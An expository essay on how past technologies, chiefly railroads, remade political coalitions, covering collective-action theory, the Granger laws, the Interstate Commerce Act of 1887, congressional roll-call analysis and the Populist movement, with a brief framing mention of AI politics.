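# How past technologies remade political coalitions and what that predicts for AI

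## What a political coalition is and how a technology can change one

A political coalition is a set of groups with different interests that act together on a political question, whether or not they share a party. New technologies have created coalitions and broken them up, because a technology moves income, jobs and danger from some people to others, and the people on each side look for allies. Railroads did this in the United States after the Civil War, nuclear power did it there and in Western Europe a century later, and the internet and industrial robots have done it since. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a similar political question in 2025 and 2026. It is not yet clear whether the people who want binding limits on advanced AI, or the people who want it built and adopted faster, will become lasting political forces or go back to voting with the parties they came from.

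Most coalitions form around a bill or an accident and break up once the bill passes or public attention moves on. A *bloc* is a coalition that has lasted through several national elections, has its own organisations and money, and has led parties to change their promises.

Size and passion alone do not meet that test. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter of a handbook on political analysis, compares the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011 with the National Rifle Association (NRA). Some Occupy members drafted workable programmes, but others rejected them because feasible demands would legitimise the system they opposed. The NRA has members across many states, the backing of gun manufacturers and a short list of demands. Congress has repeatedly voted down background checks at gun shows, although about 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans favour them.

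A *cleavage* is a lasting social division, such as the one between town and country, around which parties organise. A *realignment* is a lasting change in which groups support which party.

### Why small groups organise and large ones often do not

Suppose a legislature is considering a safety rule that would cost ten firms $100 million each, or $1 billion in all. It would be worth $20 to each of 100 million people, or $2 billion in all. So the rule is worth twice what it costs, and its beneficiaries outnumber the firms by ten million to one.

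If a $3 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of killing the rule by ten percentage points, it is worth $10 million to a single firm, which would gain by paying for the whole campaign even if the other nine gave nothing. A citizen who gives $20 to the campaign for the rule has spent as much as she could gain from the rule. Her gift makes no visible difference to the outcome, and if the rule passes without her help, she benefits anyway. If every beneficiary gave one dollar, the campaign for the rule would have $100 million, but no individual has a reason to give the dollar.

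The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group of *n* equal members has a total stake *G*, a member who acts alone collects only *G/n* if the action succeeds. That share is $100 million for each firm and $20 for each citizen, although the citizens have the larger total stake. The firms' interest in the rule is *concentrated*, and the citizens' is *diffuse*. Small groups have another advantage, which Olson (2008) explains in *Collective Action*. When one of two or ten firms refuses to pay, the others notice and can bargain with it, whereas nobody notices one refusal among millions.

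Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argues that they do so by offering *selective incentives*, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person joins. American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journal and for help in malpractice suits. The history of the Farm Bureau, the largest American farm organisation of its day, is more revealing. From 1914 the federal government shared with the states the cost of "county agents" who taught farmers better methods, and many states would pay only where farmers had formed an association. Members got priority on the agent's time. By 1921 the national federation had 466,000 members. An agreement then restricted what agents could do for the bureaus, and membership fell to 163,000 by 1933, even as the organisation was winning laws that farmers liked. Olson attributes the fall to the lost incentive. The farm depression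 of those years may also have contributed, but political success alone did not keep the members.

Olson conceded that his theory is not much use for religious and philanthropic groups. It also has trouble explaining environmental groups, which ask people to pay for clean air that everyone will breathe. On Olson's logic they should barely exist, yet the Sierra Club grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 a decade later. Melnick's 1998 essay *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* credits foundation grants and, in the long run, "purposive" incentives, or the satisfaction of serving a cause. Such groups can also pressure legislators by warning that voters who are not paying attention yet might start.

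Business does not necessarily win, either. A single industry has few firms, but business as a whole is a large group and has the same trouble organizing as other large groups. A rule that hurts one company also often helps its competitor.

### Four kinds of regulatory politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned the same idea into a classification. He sorted policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many. Gustavsson (1980) goes through each of the resulting cases in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*.

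| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | *Interest-group politics*: labour against management over unfair labour practices | *Entrepreneurial politics*: car safety laws of the 1960s |
| **Costs fall on many** | *Client politics*: a subsidy for one product | *Majoritarian politics*: social security paid from general taxes |

The invented safety rule is an example of entrepreneurial politics. Rules of that kind do pass, usually because a politician, journalist or campaigner acts on behalf of people who have not organised. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader did this by labelling votes in Congress as for or against consumers, and the press and rival candidates then used the labels. Wilson argues, as Gustavsson reports, that proposals like this tend to single out a villain, preferably a company, and that their sponsors have little reason to compromise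 because they would lose their moral appeal. Client politics is much quieter, because the industry that benefits has good reason to keep the people who pay from noticing.

Wilson also distinguished new policies from changes to old ones. Organised groups can rarely put a new kind of government power on the agenda by themselves. That takes a shift in opinion, which may come from a dramatic event, unusual leadership or ideas that build up in the media over a long time. Once the power exists, people soon take it for granted and argue about its details.

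Gustavsson objects that how the scheme classifies an issue depends on the baseline. A cut in the top tax rate looks like a benefit to a few people when compared with current law, but like a smaller burden on them when compared with no tax at all. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics itself shapes the spread of costs and benefits, since lobbyists and legislators decide who bears the costs. Its matrix therefore sorts issues by which groups have organised.

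### Moral and commercial allies

Many coalitions for regulation combine people who believe in a rule with people who profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, backed them because they closed legal competitors for a day. The two groups do not need to meet or like each other.

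The alliance holds only over particular details. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking. In one of his modern examples, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest in the early 1990s to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres, but lumber prices soared and its profit for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81 per cent.

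Yandle claimed that social regulation lasts only when both Baptists and bootleggers want it. Melnick accepts the pattern but doubts that the commercial side matters as much as Yandle thought. He argues that bootleggers are usually junior partners who did not start the policy and could not keep it going for long without the Baptists. American makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, supported the treaty restricting those chemicals only once they saw a windfall in it, and Congress later taxed the windfall away. So a company's gain from a rule is weak evidence that the company brought the rule about.

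Technology can break up such an alliance as well as create one. Yandle gives the example of AT&T's telephone monopoly. Microwave and satellite links opened new markets that regulation barred the company from entering, and the protection it had once valued became a nuisance.

### When a technology makes one group richer

Olson, Wilson and Yandle explain who will fight over a given rule. In *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Trade*, the political scientist Ronald Rogowski (1987) argued more broadly that a change in the cost of transport can rearrange the politics of a whole country.

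Rogowski's argument starts from a result that the economists Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson proved in 1941. If an economy's resources are divided into land, labour and capital, free trade benefits the owners of whichever the country has in abundance compared with the rest of the world, and harms the owners of whichever is scarce. Tariffs do the reverse. Rogowski reasons that cheaper transport has the same effect as a tariff cut, since both lower the cost of getting goods across borders. He also assumes that people who gain from a change try to continue it while the losers try to stop it, and that people who grow richer gain political influence.

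In the late nineteenth century the United States had abundant land but was short of workers and capital. Railroads and steamships should therefore have enriched farmers and hurt factory owners and their workers. The theory predicts an assertive, free-trading farm movement facing a defensive alliance of capital and labour. Rogowski saw this conflict in the Populist movement and in the presidential election of 1896, when William Jennings Bryan, the Democrat with Populist backing, lost to the Republican William McKinley. Britain had plenty of capital and labour but little land, so the theory predicts that employers and workers would unite against landowners. In Germany only labour was abundant, which should have set workers against an alliance of industrialists and landlords.

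Rogowski called the evidence for his elegant theory suggestive rather than conclusive. The railroads are a good test of the theory, and the 1896 election returns fit it poorly. Eichengreen, Haines and colleagues found in *Populists at the Polls* (2017) that Bryan did better in counties with fewer railroads. The theory also has a logical problem, because Olson expected groups as large as farmers and workers not to organise, and Rogowski's second assumption leaves out how they would turn income into influence. Michael Hiscox, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that whether people line up by class or by industry depends on how easily workers and capital can move between industries. A steelworker who cannot easily leave steel may side with the steel company.

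A technology can also change a coalition by changing who is in it. Broadstreet's *Technological shocks and democratic politics*, a review of recent research, describes work by the political scientist Aditya Dasgupta on motor pumps in the Great Plains. Pumps let farmers irrigate dry land, but only where there was groundwater. Dasgupta compared places along the edge of the Ogallala aquifer before and after pumps arrived, and found that those with groundwater moved towards the Republicans over the following decades. He argues that irrigated farming took more capital, so small family farms, which had tended to vote Democratic, gave way to larger businesses that wanted less regulation.

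### Do realignments come in cycles?

Changes like that one are slow, but a well-known school of American political science held that the big changes come suddenly and at intervals. V. O. Key wrote in 1955 of "critical elections" that reorder party loyalties, and E. E. Schattschneider and Walter Dean Burnham developed the idea. In its usual form, the theory divides American history into eras, each with a dominant party, and places the breaks at 1860, 1896 and 1932. The case for 1896 is that Republicans held the presidency for most of the next 36 years. Woodrow Wilson was the only Democrat to win it in that period, first in 1912, when the Republicans had split.

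David Mayhew's *Electoral Realignments* (2000) divided the theory into eleven testable claims, including that realignments recur on a regular cycle, bring high turnout and lead to major changes in policy. His 2002 book of the same name examined fifteen claims and concluded that "neither statistics nor stories" supported the standard calendar of realignments. The claim about policy, for instance, fits the elections of 1860 and 1932 much better than that of 1896. Eichengreen and colleagues consider the 1896 election important mainly because it kept the gold standard and high tariffs in place for almost four decades.

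Not everyone accepts Mayhew's argument that realignments are a myth. Campbell's *Party Systems and Realignments in the United States, 1868–2004* found lasting shifts in the presidential vote and the division of House seats beginning in 1894–96 and 1930–32, and a staggered one that started in 1968. Lasting shifts do seem to happen, but nobody can predict the next one by counting years from the last. A single surprising election is also poor evidence of a lasting shift, because an upset looks much the same on election night as the start of a realignment.

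### A new bloc, a split or absorption

A technology can create a new bloc by giving many people a shared interest that no existing party serves. One example in Dasgupta's research is India's Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops from the 1960s. Farmers who prospered left the Congress party, which had dominated national politics, for agrarian and regional parties that fought for farm subsidies.

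A technology can also split an existing alliance, because it rarely affects all the members alike. In June 1998, Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, a business group opposed to the Kyoto climate treaty. Limits on carbon would hurt coal most and could help natural gas, and Shell's chairman was soon talking about developing gas in countries with large coal reserves. Friends of the Earth credited public pressure for Shell's departure. That pressure and Shell's interest in gas may both have contributed.

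The last possibility is *absorption into party lines*. Many questions about a new technology begin as *cross-party issues*, which divide each party internally, so votes do not follow party lines. Over time legislators may come to vote on them by party, as they do on taxes or welfare. Wilson's former student Paul Quirk observed in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) that Wilson's scheme leaves out whether an issue sets liberals against conservatives or divides both. A cross-party coalition can bargain with two parties, and its members seldom have to choose between the cause and their party. After absorption they do have to choose, and most people have been Democrats or Republicans for longer than they have had a view on reactors or algorithms. Roll calls, the recorded votes of individual legislators, show whether absorption has happened, and the votes on railroad regulation are an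 early case to check.

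## Railroad regulation, 1867 to 1887: merchants, farmers and the Interstate Commerce Act

The House of Representatives held its first recorded votes on regulating railroad rates in March 1874. In 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which created the first major federal regulatory agency. Between those dates the Democrats went from opposing regulation to leading the campaign for it, and members came to vote on railroads much as they voted on other economic questions.

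### Why a short haul could cost more than a long one

Suppose a railroad runs 300 miles from town A to Chicago, with a stop halfway at town B. Two other lines connect A with Chicago, but only this one serves B. Carrying 100 pounds of grain to Chicago adds 10 cents to the railroad's costs if the grain starts at A and 6 cents if it starts at B. The railroad also owes interest on the money it borrowed to lay the track, however much it carries.

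At A, competition pushes the rate down to 15 cents. The railroad accepts this because 5 cents towards the interest is better than an empty car. At B, a farmer's only alternative is a wagon to another line, which costs 35 cents, so the railroad can charge 30. The farmer at B pays twice as much to send grain half as far. If grain sells in Chicago for 60 cents per 100 pounds, the farmer at A keeps 45 cents and the farmer at B keeps 30.

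Real rates in the 1870s were messier, but they followed this pattern. The historian George H. Miller, in *Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad Company v. Iowa*, describes rates that fell at competitive points, rose elsewhere and moved with the seasons. A short haul often cost more outright than a longer one over the same track in the same direction, partly because short hauls were more expensive per mile to run. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2015) attributes the pattern to joint costs, since one track serves all the traffic. A big markup on one shipment therefore does not prove that the railroad as a whole earns monopoly profits, and state-run railways priced in the same way. That is a fair defence of the railroad in the example, which might go bankrupt if it charged everyone 15 cents, but it did not help the people at B.

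Railroad rates hurt merchants as well as farmers. A grain dealer in Burlington, Iowa, on the Mississippi, bought from inland stations and sold into a world market. If the railroad charged more to carry grain to Burlington than all the way to Chicago, a Chicago dealer could outbid him in his own state. Miller found that this happened often.

### Who wanted the Granger laws

Between 1869 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed laws to control railroad rates. These became known as the Granger laws, after the Grange, a farmers' organisation. Oliver Kelley, a clerk in the Department of Agriculture, had founded the Grange with a few colleagues in December 1867 as a social and educational society with secret rituals modelled on those of the Masons. It grew fast in the Midwest. By mid-1872 Iowa had 652 of the country's 1,100 local granges, according to Bailey's *The Passage and Repeal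 of Iowa's Granger Law, 1868-1878* (1974).

Miller's research contradicted most of the case for crediting farmers with these laws. He found that the Grange had little if anything to do with drafting them, and that it opposed the Iowa law of 1874. Historians had generally credited farmers for more than 75 years because the Grange was booming when the legislatures acted and farmers looked like the main winners. The label "Granger laws" came largely from opponents, who wanted eastern readers to see the laws as an attack on property by farmers. E. L. Godkin, editor of *The Nation*, did much to spread the label.

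The Iowa law suited the merchants of the river towns. It capped rates per ton-mile on all Iowa rail traffic at roughly the level of the long-haul rates to Chicago, which removed the Chicago dealers' advantage. The Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, a major line in the state, estimated that its local freight rates were about a quarter above the new caps. It expected to lose $421,000 a year, when its net earnings had been just over $1 million, though Miller suspects it exaggerated somewhat. Both the Grange's committee in Des Moines and the railroads backed a milder bill.

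This odd alliance makes sense because almost nobody was arguing against all regulation. The common law already required carriers to charge reasonable rates. The railroads objected to legislatures writing rates into statutes, but they could accept the Illinois law of 1873, under which a commission drew up a schedule of rates and a company could defend higher ones in court. Boden (1971), reviewing Miller's book *Railroads and the Granger Laws*, called the Illinois type of law a limited victory for the railroads and identified it as the model for the federal commission of 1887. Wisconsin set rates by statute, found its law unworkable and repealed it.

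Farmers were also divided over regulation. *The Granger Laws*, a short history, notes that farmers in districts without a railroad generally opposed regulation because it might scare off the investors who would build one. Bailey found that demand for regulation followed the railroads north and west across Iowa. So a farmer's position depended partly on whether he was still waiting for a railroad or already had one and resented its prices. *The Granger Laws* also concludes that urban merchants and shippers were as active in the movement for regulation as farmers were.

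The merchants were also a small group with large stakes, the kind Olson expected to organise. But farmers still mattered, because the Grange spread hostility to the railroads' pricing and put representatives in office, and many of the merchants' customers were farmers. The farmers had no party of their own. The Anti-Monopoly party, which helped speed the Iowa law through, was mainly created by Democrats looking for a way back to power. Grange members worked and voted for both sides in the 1873 election. Iowa repealed the law in 1878.

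### Munn, Wabash and the Act of 1887

The railroads went to court against the statutes that fixed rates but did not challenge laws of the Illinois type. Counsel for the Burlington argued that a man who cannot set the price of his own labour is a slave, and that a railroad corporation had the same rights as a man. The Burlington lost in a federal court in Iowa in 1875 and appealed.

On 1 March 1877 the Supreme Court decided eight such cases together. The leading one, *Munn v. Illinois*, concerned what grain warehouses could charge. Chief Justice Morrison Waite held that a legislature could cap prices in any business "affected with the public interest", and that this included railroads. Many historians have treated the ruling as the start of laissez-faire's decline in the United States. Miller thinks it was old-fashioned, since a New York court had said in 1831 that a legislature could limit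 a railroad's tolls as it limited those of ferries and mills. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) also places the state laws in a long tradition of regulating turnpikes, bridges and ferries. The new ideas were in the railroads' briefs and in Justice Stephen Field's dissent, above all the claim that the Fourteenth Amendment, written to protect Black Americans, also shielded corporate property from rate laws.

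*Munn* also changed the mind of John Reagan, a Texas Democrat and former postmaster general of the Confederacy, who had doubted that Congress had the power to regulate railroads. From 1878 he managed a railroad bill in the House for almost a decade. A Pittsburgh Democrat had introduced an early version for independent oil refiners whom John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil was squeezing. Reagan's version banned rebates, which were refunds to favoured shippers, and *pools*, in which rival lines shared out their revenue. It also banned charging more for a short haul than for a longer one over the same route, and it left enforcement to the courts. Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican, led the Senate towards a bill that would create a commission with wide discretion, include a weak short-haul clause and leave pools legal.

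On 25 October 1886 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rate law in the *Wabash* case, because it regulated commerce between states, which only Congress could do. Scholars dispute how much the ruling contributed to the Act. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) credits it with ending a decade of stalemate, and points out that Congress had a compromise within six weeks. The historian Gabriel Kolko thought that both chambers were already determined to legislate. The Senate had passed Cullom's bill by 47 votes to 4 in May 1886, and the House had passed Reagan's by 192 to 41 in July. *Wabash* may have hurried the two sides into a compromise, but both chambers already had majorities for regulation.

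The compromise included Reagan's ban on pools and the Senate's commission. The short-haul clause was stronger than the Senate's version, but the new Interstate Commerce Commission could grant exceptions. Railroads also had to publish their rates, stop paying rebates and charge only what was "reasonable and just". The House approved the final text by 219 to 41, and President Grover Cleveland signed it on 4 February 1887.

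### Who gained from the Act

Historians and economists disagree about who benefited from the Interstate Commerce Act. In the traditional account, the Act protected shippers from monopoly, and supporters of this view point out that short-haul rates fell afterwards. Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads were the real beneficiaries. Their private agreements to hold up long-haul rates had kept breaking down, and the government now held up the rates for them. The evidence for his view is that long-haul rates rose and became steadier.

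Both sets of rates moved as described, which counts against the view that only one side won. In *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), Gilligan and his co-authors argue that the Act was a compromise that served both some railroads and the short-haul shippers, because the two groups had different strength in the House and Senate and a bill had to pass both.

In the example of towns A and B, a short-haul rule could benefit both the railroad and the farmer at B. The railroad may no longer charge more from B than from A. It could cut B's rate to 15 cents, or raise A's to 30 and risk losing that traffic. But its rivals at A have captive towns of their own and face the same rule, so every line now has a reason to raise the rate from A. If the two towns ship equal amounts before and after the change, the railroad earns more than before only if the common rate settles above 22.5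 cents. The farmer at B gains at any rate under 30 cents. The farmer at A, who had benefited from the competition, pays more at any rate above 15 cents.

The three economists tested this on share prices from 1884 to 1888. If investors expected the Act to raise a company's profits, its shares should have risen more than general market conditions explain around two events, the *Wabash* ruling and the commission's first decisions in the spring of 1887. Coal companies, which were large short-haul shippers, gained about 16 per cent over both events, and five groups of railroads gained between 2 and 13 per cent. Of the railroads, the southern lines gained the most, although they had the most successful cartel of the period and Kolko's theory predicts the largest gains for lines whose private cartels had failed.

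These figures come from a working paper, and the published version is less favourable to part of the theory. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1990) still found unusual gains for railroads and shippers as the Act approached, but the commission's early readings of the short-haul clause then reversed some of the railroads' gains. They concluded that this did not fit the view of the clause as an important instrument of regulation. The evidence still supports a mixed bargain, though the clause may not have produced it. With only two events, each spread over two months, other news could also have affected share prices.

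### How members of Congress voted

If the Act was a bargain between economic interests, members of Congress from districts with a lot at stake in railroads should have voted in line with those interests. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, examined every significant roll call on the subject from 1874 to 1887 and found that party and region predicted the votes better than districts' economic interests did.

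Their method places each member of Congress as a dot on a map. For each vote, a computer looks for the straight line that best separates the yeas from the nays. It then shifts the dots to reduce the number of members on the wrong side, redraws the lines, and repeats until the fit stops improving. The calculation used over ten million individual votes from 1789 to 1985. A congressman who served three terms in this period had about 900 chances to vote, at most 40 or so of them on railroads, so his dot shows who his usual allies were.

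In the 1880s the map's left-right axis separated Democrats from Republicans. It also separated southern Democrats, who were the left of American politics on economic questions, from northern Democrats. The up-down axis separated farm states from big cities, mainly in the North.

A score measures how well the map accounts for a vote, from 0 if it is no better than guessing that everyone voted with the majority to 1 if it places everyone correctly. If 100 members are on the losing side, that guess makes 100 mistakes. If the line on the map misplaces only 30 members, it makes 70 per cent fewer mistakes, so the score is 0.70.

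On 7 January 1885, for example, O'Neill, a Pennsylvania Republican, moved to strike the short-haul clause from Reagan's bill. He lost by 90 to 128. Democrats opposed him by 112 to 24, and Republicans supported him by 62 to 14. The line on the map slanted because a few Democrats from north-eastern cities sided with O'Neill and a few midwestern Republicans sided with Reagan. The line misplaced 28 members, fewer than a guess based on party alone, and scored 0.68.

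The railroad votes had not always divided so clearly by region. The table compares Poole and Rosenthal's scores for House votes on railroads with their scores for all other votes in the same Congress.

| Railroad votes taken in | Number of railroad votes | Score on railroad votes | Score on other votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 1878 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1881 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
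| 1882 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 1884–85 | 23 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1886–87 | 11 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Poole and Rosenthal conclude that railroad regulation at first produced no systematic voting pattern and was later "mapped" onto members' usual alignments. This description fits the votes from 1878 to 1885. When the Reagan bill passed the House in December 1878, both parties split, with Democrats voting 69 to 49 in favour and Republicans 68 to 55, and members' usual alignments predicted their votes barely better than guessing. By December 1884 those alignments predicted the railroad votes better than the other votes of that Congress. The fit was weaker in 1886–87, but that figure includes procedural motions and lopsided final votes, on which members could make symbolic choices. The four contested votes of late July 1886 together scored 0.72.

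The House vote of 1874 fits the regional pattern well, but with the parties on the opposite sides from 1886. George McCrary, an Iowa Republican, had proposed a federal board with power to set maximum rates, and the House passed his bill by 121 to 115. Democrats voted against it by 69 to 5, and those from the former Confederacy and Kentucky by 31 to 1. Republicans supported it by 116 to 44, with most of the dissenters from the Northeast. The Republican Senate never took it up. In 1886 the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 to 104, and Democrats from the South and the border states voted for Reagan's by 69 to 2.

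So a party's first votes on railroad regulation poorly predicted its eventual position. The evidence for the early years is also limited, with only nine House votes between 1874 and 1882, some of them on whether to debate a bill.

The new coalition nearly split over race in December 1884. James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, moved to amend the Reagan bill to ban racial discrimination in passenger service. O'Hara had long supported civil rights and was probably sincere. Other Republicans saw a chance to kill the bill, since southern members would probably not vote for railroad regulation that included equal treatment. The amendment passed 134 to 97. Every Republican who voted supported it, as did most northern Democrats, while southern Democrats opposed it 65 to 2.

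Reagan immediately had the House adjourn, on an almost pure party vote. Over the next day the majority swung back and forth. An amendment allowing "separate but equal" facilities finally passed by 132 to 124, without a single Republican vote, because enough northern Democrats had changed sides. Some of them may have sincerely opposed segregation but cared more about the railroad bill. The House passed the bill in January, but it died when the Senate would not agree to it. No amendment about prices or commissions had hurt Reagan as much, because his supporters understood that changing one economic provision could undo the rest. The race amendment threatened the bill because it divided Democrats over an issue unrelated to freight.

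In the Senate, where the Republicans had a slim majority, party discipline counted for more. In May 1886 senators fought over two wordings of the short-haul clause, one from a Democrat and a milder one from George Edmunds, a Vermont Republican. Edmunds's version lost 23 to 24, then won 27 to 24 later the same day after a few absent Republicans arrived. Poole and Rosenthal calculated how each wording would affect prices along a line of four cities, found almost no difference, and wrote that the fight puzzled them.

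*The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (1993) also tested the economic explanation, with the measures of local interest that Gilligan and his colleagues had used, such as railroad capital, the return on railroad investment and the value of farmland. Guessing that everyone voted with the majority would have been right for 56 per cent of members on the choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's. The economic measures correctly predicted 81 per cent of members' votes, the map 92 per cent, and the two together 96 per cent. On the final vote, members from places where railroads earned more were less likely to support the compromise, although the mixed-bargain theory implies that railroads should have liked it.

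The economic measures are crude, and most of them describe whole states. But even better local data would have trouble explaining why a seat's vote on railroads tended to change when the seat changed party, even though the local economy had not. Economic interests may still have mattered in the bargaining over the bill's terms, which took place before the roll calls and does not show up in them.

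Poole and Rosenthal offer two reasons why votes on a new issue come to follow existing political divisions. Members need time to learn how the issue relates to their other commitments. And few voters could judge a clause on short-haul pricing, so a member who voted with his usual allies gave them an easy sign that he had probably voted the right way. In the debate of 1884, Abram Hewitt, a Democrat from New York, treated railroad regulation as part of a wider fight against business. He complained that the House that had resisted the gold standard and forced through a silver bill was now imposing "reactionary measures upon the commerce of the country".

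The Act's most dependable supporters were therefore southerners, although the House mostly debated routes between Chicago and New York. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that southerners did not need persuading. Northern investors increasingly owned the South's railroads, so cheaper freight would also move money from North to South. Oliver Kelley, the founder of the Grange, had hoped to unite the West and the South against the industrial East. That alliance formed in the House, mostly within the Democratic Party and with help from some midwestern Republicans. In the 1890s the People's Party tried to turn it into a separate party.

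## Railroads and the Populist vote, 1870 to 1900

The People's Party won 8.5 per cent of the vote in the presidential election of 1892, four months after its founding convention. In 1896 it backed the Democratic candidate, who lost, and by 1900 it had few voters left. Its supporters, the Populists, wanted the federal government to own the railroads. County returns from these elections show how much of the party's support railroads explain. The returns also help explain why farmers lost political ground when cheaper transport should have made them richer.

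### From the Grange to the People's Party

The Populist party was the last in a line of farmers' organisations. The Grange was strongest in the early and middle 1870s, around the time of the Granger laws. The Greenback party came next and demanded paper money that the government would not have to redeem in gold. James Weaver, its presidential candidate in 1880, later ran for president as a Populist.

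A southern cotton farmer often had only one local merchant, who sold him supplies on credit and then bought his crop. In the 1880s the Farmers' Alliance set up cooperatives to do both jobs on better terms, which gave farmers the kind of private reason to join that Olson thought large groups need. In 1888 the makers of jute wrapping for cotton bales raised its price by more than 60 per cent just before the harvest, and the following year the Alliance persuaded farmers to wrap their bales in cotton cloth instead. But most of the cooperatives had failed by the early 1890s, and many members turned to politics.

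In May 1891 a mass meeting in Cincinnati called for a new party, and the Alliance's council backed the idea that November. The Populist Party held its founding convention in Omaha on 4 July 1892, with 1,366 of the planned 1,776 delegates. In the party's platform, the delegates declared that the railroads would either "own the people or the people must own the railroads". They also wanted strict civil-service rules for railroad workers, so that no administration could use the new government jobs to increase its power. Their other demands included a graduated income tax, an eight-hour day and the unlimited coinage of silver.

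Weaver won 67 per cent of the vote in Nevada, 57 per cent in Colorado and 50 per cent in Kansas, but only 5 per cent in Iowa and 1 per cent in New York. Nevada and Colorado had silver mines, but Kansas and Iowa were both farm states. *Populism and the First Wave of Globalization* (Klein, Persson and Sharp, 2020) cites the historian Jeffrey Ostler's explanation for the gap between them. He argued that Iowa's Democrats and Republicans had both responded to farmers' complaints with state reforms, which left a third party with little to offer.

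### Why silver replaced the railroads

Congress had in effect stopped coining silver in 1873, and prices in general fell over the next two decades. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for a dollar a bushel owed the equivalent of 1,000 bushels. If wheat fell to 60 cents, he owed 1,667. *Free silver* meant that the government would coin all the silver people brought to it, valuing 16 ounces of silver at one ounce of gold. Silver had become much cheaper than that, so people would have brought in a lot of it, the money supply would have grown, and prices would probably have risen. The dollar would also have fallen against foreign currencies, which would have helped farmers who exported.

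Silver attracted allies whom public ownership of the railroads did not. Mining states wanted a buyer for their metal, and many southern Democrats wanted higher cotton prices. In 1893, after a financial panic, the Democratic president Grover Cleveland called Congress into special session to end the Treasury's regular silver purchases. Both parties split by region. In the Senate, 15 of the 18 Democrats who voted against him were southerners, and seven of the eight Republicans who did so came from silver-producing states. Some Populists wanted the government to take over the railroads, while others only wanted it to regulate freight rates. The 1887 Act had also given shippers part of what they wanted, which may have made the railroad question less urgent.

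The Populists also needed the Democrats' voters. Weaver had won only 22 of 444 electoral votes, mostly in states where Cleveland did badly, which suggested that the two parties were competing for the same people. In 1896 the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan of Nebraska on a free-silver platform, and the Populists nominated him too, with a different candidate for vice-president. Bryan criticised the railroads' rates but left out public ownership and campaigned almost entirely on silver. Southern Populists found this *fusion* hardest to accept. The Democrats held power in the South and were taking the vote away from Black people, with whom southern Populists had sought an understanding.

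Bryan won 46.7 per cent of the vote and 176 of the 224 electoral votes he needed. Another 19,436 votes in the right states would have made him president. After his defeat the Populists had neither a candidate nor a main issue of their own. Crop prices had begun to rise in 1896, as new gold from South Africa and Western Australia added some of the money that silver was supposed to supply. The West German Greens, another party that grew out of opposition to a technology, survived under an electoral system that gave small parties seats.

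### Who stayed away

The Omaha delegates had declared that rural and urban workers had the same interests and enemies. Some Populists proposed public works and an end to court orders against strikes, and the union leader Eugene Debs endorsed Bryan. Yet Bryan won only 12 of the 82 cities with more than 45,000 people, most of them in the South.

The main obstacle to an alliance between farmers and factory workers was that farmers wanted wheat to cost more and workers bought bread. A worker without a mortgage had little to gain from inflation, and his wages might not keep up with it. The Republican candidate, William McKinley, promised tariffs to protect industrial jobs. Some employers warned their workers that orders would fall if William Jennings Bryan won, and a few fired his supporters.

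Many northern farmers did not join the Populists either. Eichengreen and colleagues give Civil War pensions as one reason. By the 1890s more than half of elderly native-born men in the North drew these pensions, which were worth about 30 per cent of average earnings, and tariffs supplied most of the federal revenue that paid for them. A veteran with a farm might therefore vote for the party of high tariffs even though he exported wheat. They did not have the county records to test how many votes this decided.

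### Which demands became law

The older parties later enacted several Populist demands. Constitutional amendments in 1913 allowed a federal income tax and the direct election of senators. Populists had wanted government warehouses where farmers could store crops after the harvest and borrow against them until prices recovered. The Warehouse Act of 1916 let farmers use receipts from licensed warehouses as security for loans. Congress also created federal farm-loan banks in 1916 and another set of farm-credit banks in 1923. By then reformers in both older parties had their own reasons for such laws, so it is hard to say how much the Populists contributed to them.

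Free silver never became law, and the government never took over the railroads permanently, although it ran them for a time around the First World War. The Populists had given up their independence for silver, and they would have done better to campaign on an income tax and farm credit.

### Were farmers really worse off?

The economic historian Douglass North argued that the farmers' complaints did not fit the evidence. Crop prices fell, but so did the prices of the things farmers bought, and the ratio between the two, farmers' *terms of trade*, held steady or improved. Freight rates also fell over the long run. Most specialists came to doubt the farmers' case. In a survey of Economic History Association economists published in 1995, only 22 per cent agreed that the midwestern protest was a reaction to farmers' worsening economic position, and 52 per cent disagreed.

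North was probably right about the average farmer, but many farmers could still have had a real grievance. The terms of trade leave out debt. The farmer who borrowed $1,000 in the earlier example may get as many boots for a bushel of wheat as before, but he needs two-thirds more bushels to repay the loan. Mortgages of the time typically ran for five years or longer. The choice of dates also matters. Freight rates fell for most of the period after the Civil War, but the economic historian Mark Aldrich found that in real terms they rose from the early 1880s until the late 1890s, which is when the Alliance and the People's Party grew.

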